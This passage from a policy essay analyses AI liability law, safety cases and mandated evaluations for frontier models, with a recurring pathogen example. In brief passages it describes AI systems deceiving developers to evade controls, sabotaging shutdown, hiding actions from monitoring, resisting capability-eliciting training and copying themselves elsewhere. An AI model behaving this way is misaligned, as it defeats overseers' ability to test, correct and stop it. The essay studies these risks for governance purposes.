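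Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer was careless, but to set the award it still has to estimate how likely a pandemic was, even though none happened. Experts who disagreed a hundredfold about the value of a safety test would disagree as widely about that probability, and the award would vary by the same factor.

Causation is hard to prove even for ordinary accidents. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that this rule does not specify who is responsible when several companies' agents interact. One company's agent may hand a task to another's, which calls a third, without anyone having chosen that combination.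 Courts could divide the blame only if the systems recorded their exchanges, and she wants lawmakers to require such records. These records would also help a court trace a single model's part in an attack.

The objection most relevant to the pathogen case is deliberate misuse. Courts often hold that a defendant is not responsible for harm caused by a stranger's crime, unless the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct dangerous. A claimant could argue that this exception covers a model known to help with weapons, but a developer would contest that. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, told US senators that existing law will not sufficiently deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. A strict liability statute could settle the question, but it would also make developers liable for attacks that no safeguard could have stopped. Someone else may also have altered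 the model, and Keith reports panelists' doubts about assigning blame when several parties have modified an openly available one.

Weil has also warned that if small accidents bring huge awards, companies may work to eliminate them without making a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on his proposal, he answers that punitive damages should apply only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. In the toxin case, the extra award would be available if the most cost-effective fix was a stronger filter for all biological weapons questions, but not if it was to block one recipe. That limit is sensible, but it gives the court another technical dispute to settle.

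*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) is a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted tort law mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil calls his prescriptions much more controversial than his account of existing law. His strongest argument is that liability covers risks that no regulator has thought of. His opponents have the better case on pandemics, where the remedy depends on a smaller accident happening first, a court measuring the larger risk correctly, and a developer taking the prospect of liability seriously years before any judgment.

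### Proposals in Congress

None of the main proposals in Washington adopts Weil's punitive damages. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to all AI systems, with no threshold for size or computing power. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. Developers would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" under foreseeable use or misuse, even if they had "exercised all possible care". To prove careless design, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

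Several of the bill's clauses address the weaknesses Shavell described. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system may be liable in its place, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. A claimant has four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, without proof of the specific fault. These clauses help people harmed by a chatbot or a trading system, but they do little in the case of a pandemic, because no deployer could cover the loss either and the bill doesn't require insurance.

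The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's new commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would also void such terms and would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

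Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would allow similar negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop such conduct. The bill is narrower than the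 principle quoted from Hawley in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability.

This is a negligence standard with criminal penalties, and it fills a gap in the law. Federal computer crime law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright considers hard to show when a company did not know what its agent was doing. Without the words "had reason to know," a developer could protect itself by not testing for hacking ability. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the pathogen case.

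Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, released the other proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7. It is a discussion draft, according to her news release as carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the same House proposal. Together, Trahan's two texts would combine duties before release with claims after harm, the combination Shavell's model supports.

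Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The AI LEAD Act, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes first. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but considers the outcome uncertain under a Republican president.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Union has kept strict liability for defective products and abandoned a proposal for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output, though the victim would still have had to show fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

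The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains in force. Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the injured person need not prove fault. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not by itself reduce the maker's liability, a clearer rule than the American position on misuse.

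The directive has limits that matter for frontier models. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, property damage and lost personal data, so a company cannot claim if an AI agent wrecks its systems. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. In member states that choose to keep the defense, a maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it released the product, could not have revealed the defect. This defense rarely succeeds for a product like a toaster, but methods for testing frontier models are immature, so a developer could argue that no available test would have found the dangerous capability.

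### When compliance becomes a defense

Developers often ask for protection from lawsuits in return for meeting a safety standard, and the strength of that protection can vary widely. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates an applicable product safety law counts as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. A court may consider compliance, but compliance does not rule out a finding of defect. A developer that met the standard could therefore still lose a lawsuit if it ignored a further danger.

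An early draft of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in 2025, would have given a developer an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the claimant proves every element of it. As enacted, SB 813 makes an audit only relevant evidence. The change protects victims but gives developers less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

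A complete defense can turn the certifier's minimum standard into a ceiling, because the law no longer rewards developers for doing more. Consider again the $100,000 filter that would avert $250,000 of expected harm, and suppose the certifier does not require it. A developer facing ordinary negligence liability should install the filter. A certified developer with a complete defense saves $100,000 by leaving it out, while the public carries the risk.

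This would not matter if the standard already required every worthwhile precaution. The regulator in Shavell's model lacks the information to write such a standard, and a certifier of frontier models probably does too. The danger grows as a standard gets older, and is greatest where the developer writes the standard itself, as with a published framework.

Legislatures can soften the bargain by making certification a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The claimant then has to show what the certifier missed, which requires access to the developer's internal tests and discussions. The presumption also does little for developers under strict liability, which applies however careful they were, so a legislature that adopted Weil's approach would have to offer them something else.

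Another option is to give developers narrow immunity. The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect a developer from claims over errors when a learned professional uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documentation of the product's limitations and failure modes and keep it up to date. It would lose the protection if it let the documentation go out of date, acted recklessly, or committed willful misconduct. Some shift of responsibility is reasonable because a doctor or lawyer can check an answer before acting on it. But a developer could meet the disclosure condition by accurately describing a serious weakness without fixing it.

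A cap on damages has the same effect as limited assets. If the law capped liability at $1 billion, a developer worth $500 billion would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $1 billion one. The Price-Anderson Act, which Keith's panel discussed as a model for AI, has capped the nuclear industry's liability since 1957, but it also requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Federal regulators license every plant and prescribe its safety systems in detail, so the industry's precautions do not depend on the threat of damages. Frontier developers are not subject to comparable licensing, and without it, a cap would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on them to take precautions.

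## Safety cases: requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough

Liability applies after an injury, and the claimant usually has to prove what caused it. A law could instead require the developer to explain, before release, why its model is safe enough, and keep the model off the market until a reviewer accepts the explanation. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect it to contain an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for use in a stated setting.

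Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries mostly relied on design rules until a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made companies think about the safety of a whole system. The UK's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 then made a safety case a legal condition of running an oil or gas platform.

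### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its lift will not fall and offers cable test results as evidence. The results show only that each cable held a certain weight, so the manufacturer must also argue that any one of the lift's four cables can carry the full load and that no single fault could break all four. A reviewer can then challenge each part separately, for example by asking whether rust could weaken every cable at once.

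Buhl and colleagues add the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The lift's case might cover ten passengers and twenty years of use, and the maker would need a new case for a heavier load. Buhl and colleagues also presume that a system is unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A list of the tests a developer ran, however long, is therefore not a safety case unless the developer explains why passing them shows that the system is safe enough.

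Requiring a safety case addresses the main weakness of a plan-based duty, which is that the plan may be lax. A frontier AI framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers only one. But Buhl and colleagues say the case must also justify the framework, including its choice of danger thresholds. A developer that had set its thresholds too high would have to defend them to the reviewer.

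### A small case for the pathogen example

A developer might claim that a new model will not give a novice material help in making a pathogen capable of causing mass casualties. The claim covers one year of public access through a chat service, with the model weights on the developer's own servers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the possible arguments for such a claim to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, who could not steal it in any circumstances, or may be in jail. Similarly, the developer can argue that the model is unable to give this help or that the developer's safeguards would prevent it.

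The inability argument depends on a proxy test, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, because nobody can safely check whether a novice would make a weapon successfully. Clymer and colleagues describe the following steps, adapted here to this example.

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have found the main ways a novice could use the model | A report by specialists who tried to misuse it | Attackers find another way, such as connecting the model to laboratory planning software |
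| A model that fails the proxy test could not help in any of those ways | Expert comparison of the test with the real task | A written exam misses the ability to coach someone through practical problems |
| The model fails the test even after extra training on expert answers | Scores before and after the training | The training examples are too few or too similar |
| Such training brings out whatever ability the model has | Experiments with abilities the testers already know about | The model would succeed by a method unlike the examples, or resists the training |
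| The model will remain incapable for the year | Forecasts and repeated tests | Better prompts or tools raise its performance after release |

In the earlier example, the developer relied on a written virology exam. A safety case would have required it to state its assumption that a model that fails the exam cannot help a novice in practice. This weak step in the argument would then have been written down before release, though a reviewer would still have had to notice it.

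Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If the danger threshold is 50 percent on the exam, a score of 48 percent is weak evidence that a model is safe, since a better prompt could make up the difference. The evidence is much stronger if the model also fails much easier versions of the task. They consider the inability argument potentially strong, but expect it to stop working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The argument may already have stopped working for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

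Once a model can help with pathogens, the developer has to base its safety case on its safeguards. If a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, an attacker who sends 200 differently worded requests still has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The developer might close any account after three blocked requests, which cuts the chance to about 3 percent per account. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets 150 attempts and a 78 percent chance, so the developer would also have to show that one person cannot open many accounts.

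The argument also assumes that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter, and that the 99 percent figure will hold in use. Testers may spend a few weeks looking for ways around a filter, while the public can keep trying for a year. One answer might not be enough to make a pathogen, which would help the developer's case, but the developer would have to show that too.

### What the proposals would have regulators do

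Clymer and colleagues were responding partly to the first version of SB 1047, which would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" without specifying what evidence would support one. They want regulators to set the acceptable probability of each kind of harm, lower for worse harms, and to publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases. An outside team would submit a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, and the regulator would decide after hearing both sides. Auditors would continue monitoring after release, and the regulator would revoke its approval immediately if new evidence undermined the safety case.

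They also want regulators to turn the guidelines into fixed standards where possible. Aviation rules, for instance, require a navigation system to locate an aircraft to within a stated distance with a stated reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to avoid such rigid rules, and that developers should keep revising their safety cases as a system changes. Both positions have merit. A fixed rule on protecting model weights would save every developer from arguing the same point, but a fixed pass mark on a virology exam would let developers skip explaining why the exam matters.

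For now, Buhl and colleagues ask governments only to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, to fund research, to support independent reviewers, and to consider using the cases to judge compliance with future regulation. They are cautious because in 2024 there were no settled methods for writing these cases, and neither developers nor regulators had enough staff able to review them.

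The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic that year. Its researchers have published template arguments, including one that a system is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks and another that a developer's controls would contain a system that tried to cause harm. Reviewers can compare a developer's submission against these templates. Feakins and colleagues found that the cyber template cites evidence for a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but omits the argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

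Their larger criticism is that such work concentrates on release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests before delivery are only one part of the case. They want AI developers to start the safety case early, record choices such as which biology texts to leave out of the training data, and maintain the case until they retire the model. A regulator following this advice would need access during training and would have to keep reviewing the case after release.

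### Who has to prove what

A clause for the pathogen example might read: *a developer shall not release a frontier model until the agency has accepted a written case, supported by evidence, that release will not give a novice material help in making a pathogen capable of causing mass casualties.* This requires the same result as the draft outcome duty, but the developer has to demonstrate it before release.

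A developer that releases a harmless model without testing it complies with the outcome duty but breaches the duty to produce a safety case. If a developer instead submits an honest and thorough case, the agency accepts it, and an outside team later discovers the coaching problem, the developer has met the duty to produce a safety case but has been in breach of the outcome duty since release. It would then have to repair the case or withdraw the model.

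Under a safety case, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer, as it would under the senators' proposal of September 2026. If nobody can tell whether a model gives novices real help, the model stays off the market. The senators would have developers prove only that they were taking reasonable steps, whereas a safety case requires proof about the risk that remains after those steps.

The duty's strictness also depends on the required degree of proof. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during the period of use as an example of an acceptable limit. Buhl and colleagues' sample case uses a yearly probability of one in 10 million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a model in use for one year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. If a statute required a safety case but set no limit, the agency would have to choose one.

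Developers' proposals from late 2026 allocate the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's draft federal bill would place it on the government. The Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

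On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined rules that would go further. They would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that the rules would allow training or use to be blocked when a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Companies that complied would remain liable in tort, so an accepted safety case would not be a complete defense and companies would still have reason to take further precautions.

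OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a principle closer to a safety case. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a defined capability threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what part governments would play. Unless a law gives someone the power to reject the proof, the principle would only require developers to write a document.

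### OpenAI's September 2026 statement

OpenAI had already applied the idea to training. On September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The documentation would "ideally" amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI did not propose requiring one. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

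*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a report in the Chinese financial press, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which cover technical protections, management, and the investigation of incidents. The documentation must cover the model's training, its isolation from outside systems, and live monitoring. A colleague outside the group that wrote it then looks for weaknesses and prepares a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all affected training.

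In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. These remain the company's own rules, and the people who can veto a run work for it. OpenAI has also resisted giving that power to government. Days before the September statement, it proposed international safety standards that it said were not a system of licensing or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Its blueprint for federal law, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would have the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but not "approve or block deployments".

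In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed the September guidelines and thought that fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of current practice. But he doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, that they rely on listing risks, because a developer can't address a danger that nobody has listed.

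### The Nimrod and the danger of advocacy

The loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft shows how badly a safety case can fail. The aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe, not to enemy fire. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before, after nearly four years of work and at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

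*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the government inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

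Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, made a more general criticism in 2011. As Clymer and colleagues summarize it, safety arguments often leave out important dangers, and the people who assess them may not notice. This is likely because a team whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and the reviewer begins from the team's account of what could go wrong. The Nimrod safety case at least concerned a known aircraft and well-understood physics. Frontier AI developers often have no validated method for showing that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is harmless, so they may rely on confident prose instead. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

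Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that, with proper skill and care, the people preparing the Nimrod safety case would have found the fire risk and the accident would not have happened. This defense of safety cases is weaker for AI, where a skilled and careful team may still lack a test that would reveal the danger.

Defenders of safety cases propose independent challenge as a remedy for one-sided argument. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). For AI, Clymer and colleagues would keep the developer's case and pay outside experts to put at least as much effort into writing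 an opposing one. This is better than OpenAI's dissent report, whose author works for the same company as the team under review. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so challengers need to be independent and have a duty to look for danger. Even then, two able teams can argue over an unvalidated test when neither can show what it measures.

Another reply is that developers should state their confidence in each step, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. This at least shows how far a case falls short. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure of each of the five steps in the table. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 77 percent. Suppose also that, if the argument is wrong, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that year. That possibility alone creates a yearly risk of about one in 4,400, which is within the 0.1 percent limit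 but more than 2,000 times the one in 10 million limit. Even if the doubts overlapped completely, so that the argument was 95 percent likely to be right, the risk would be 500 times the stricter limit.

The 95 percent figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Feakins and colleagues observe that the great majority of research on AI safety cases discusses the probability of harm in words rather than numbers, and they expect many numerical methods from other industries to work poorly on systems this complex. Car makers and plant operators can also derive their safety targets from established standards, which frontier AI lacks. A stated 95 percent may therefore be only the opinion of the people who wrote the safety case, but it is still useful because a reviewer can ask what it is based on.

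The remaining reply is that the regulator should refuse permission when the evidence is missing, because the system is presumed unsafe. Companies have occasionally delayed training voluntarily for similar reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security reported. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In both cases the company decided for itself when it had enough evidence to continue.

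An agency would find it harder to refuse approval if no developer could supply the missing evidence, because applying the rule consistently would keep every sufficiently capable model off the market until testing improved. British safety law offers a compromise. Companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may forgo a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than Learned Hand's test, which simply compares cost and benefit. But Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending human civilization, the severity of the harm is effectively infinite, and no precaution looks disproportionate. A regulator would have to decide how much weight to give such possibilities before it could judge whether a safety case was good enough.

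## Prescribed evaluations and safeguards

A prescribed practice is a test, safeguard or procedure that the law, or a rule made under it, requires developers to carry out. Checking whether a developer did so is easier than reviewing a safety case, where the regulator has to judge an argument and two competent reviewers may disagree. A developer that skipped the practice is in breach even if its model is harmless.

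Rules vary widely in how much they prescribe. "Mandatory testing" might mean only that a developer must run some test of its own choosing, or that it may not release a model that scores above a stated threshold.

### Four grades of prescription

The illustrative clauses below again address the danger that a frontier model could help a novice make a pathogen. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Grade | Illustrative clause | What the developer still chooses |
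|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Before release, a developer shall test its model for dangerous capabilities and keep the results. | The risks, the tests and the response |
| Named risk | The tests shall cover whether the model gives a novice material help in making a pathogen. | The tests and the response |
| Named test | The developer shall use the agency's published novice trial. | The response |
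| Pass mark | The developer shall not release the model if its users succeed over 10 percentage points more often than a control group. | How to bring the score down |

A bare duty to test is the easiest requirement to defend. Legislators don't need to know which tests are good, and the large developers already test their models, so the duty adds little to their work. It prohibits releasing a powerful model untested, but a developer could comply by running a test of only ten questions.

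A law that names the risks to be tested prevents a developer from leaving out a subject on which its model might do badly. Legislators can take the list from state definitions of catastrophic risk, which already cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Mistakes in the list do fairly little harm. A needless test wastes money and staff time, and developers can still test for a danger that the list omits, though they have less reason to.

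Prescribing a specific test makes results comparable and stops developers from picking the easiest one. If every developer runs the same test, an agency can see that one company's model helps novices three times as much as another's. But a flawed test would give every company false reassurance, and developers that know the questions could train their models to do well on those and little else.

A pass mark takes the decision about release away from the company when it has the most to lose by holding back. It also relies most heavily on the science of evaluation. Suppose the trial has 50 people in each group, 10 percent of the control group succeed, and the model raises the true success rate to 25 percent. The real effect of 15 points exceeds the 10-point limit. The trial would nevertheless measure a difference of 10 points or less about 30 percent of the time by chance, and a developer allowed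 a second attempt would pass about half the time. The rule would therefore have to fix the number of participants and attempts as well as the score. Whether any existing evaluation deserves this much legal weight is disputed.

A good pass mark needs evidence linking test scores to real harm. US car safety rules specify a crash into a barrier with an instrumented dummy and cap the dummy's head injury score at 700. Within that limit, manufacturers can shape the car's body as they like, so a pass mark can leave more freedom over design than a rule that names a particular safeguard. Regulators could choose a number because researchers had linked such scores to real skull and brain injuries. No comparable data link a model's score on a virology test to the chance of a pandemic.

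The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program, and the results would inform later regulation. Violations would carry a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

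### Reporting deadlines

None of the frontier AI laws enacted so far specifies a test or a passing score. Their most precise provisions are the deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, which are 15 days in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York. To prove that a report was late, the attorney general needs little more than the dates when the developer learned of the incident and when it reported it.

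However, how strict the deadline is depends on what starts it. Under SB 53, if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer has to report this only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't require a company to notice incidents promptly, which would need a separate rule on monitoring.

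### The shutdown capability in the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, specifies what a safeguard must be able to do. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment requiring companies to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The rule would cover companies that give outsiders access to a system built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability.

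The bill requires a shutdown capability but doesn't specify how well it must work. It sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. The secretary would publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, which could arrive three months after the binding rule. The bill only tells the secretary to consider throttling, or slowing a system down, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and TechTarget both present it as part of the required capability.

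The secretary could order a shutdown once a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Examples are a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or behaves in a way its developer did not intend and kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order. In the pathogen example, where an outside team finds that a released model can coach novices but nobody has yet come to harm, the secretary would probably have no power to act. The company would be able to shut the model down but could decide not to. DW similarly says that even if the bill passes, it will depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

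A switch also works only on computers that the company controls, so nobody can turn off every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. The bill covers companies that provide access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights might fall outside it. The secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions each year, and could close this gap, but developers still could not shut down every downloaded copy.

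The case for a pass mark is stronger for shutdown tests than for pathogen tests, because an inspector can measure the result directly. A rule could require a company to stop all inference within 30 minutes in an annual drill. The drill would identify a company that had a written shutdown policy but no working way to carry it out, though it would not test what happens when a model resists shutdown or has copied itself elsewhere.

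### Standards for AI agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September 2026, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organizations that use AI agents. The standards would explain how to keep an inventory of every agent, verify who built it, monitor it in real time and revoke its access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would also cover tamper-proof logs, that NIST would have a year to write them, and that most organizations could choose whether to follow them. Federal agencies and their contractors, however, would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The sponsors' description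 does not specify how frontier developers should test models before release.

NIST's choice of methods would affect companies' sales. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, and Infoblox, which sells tools for managing them, both support the bill. Infoblox's chief legal officer praised it for promoting standards built on existing infrastructure such as the domain name system. Those standards may be sound engineering, but when a rule names a technique, the companies that sell it gain customers. A general duty of care names no technique, so it gives them no such reason to lobby.

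### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, developers would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful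 AI in the US*).

The bill sets an exact computing threshold but defines the banned capabilities less precisely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. When they unveiled the bill three weeks later, the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The change could decide whether a model already on sale is legal, since current models match people on many written tests. Neither version specifies which domains count, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

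The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, and treats these as part of the definition of superintelligence. Some of these descriptions fit ordinary software. For example, a coding assistant accelerates AI research a little, and a chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human. Someone would therefore have to decide how much of a capability brings a system under the ban.

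The bill therefore names risks and bans the release of systems that pose them, but it specifies no test or passing score. Until the department specified them, the ban would work like an outcome duty backed by prison sentences, and developers would have little more certainty than under a duty of care. The bill remains in committee and was unlikely to pass from the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a bill aimed at one capability, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. A narrower ban would be easier to turn into a test, but only if legislators decided how much human involvement would exempt a system.

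### Certainty and a common floor

Prescription benefits companies mainly by letting them know before release whether they have complied. They can budget for and schedule a named test, and lawyers cannot later argue that a reasonable company would have used a different one. Official discretion can be worse for companies than a demanding rule. In June 2026, federal officials in practice limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI, an advocacy group that favors binding federal rules, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting models, and standards whose enforcement does not depend on politics.

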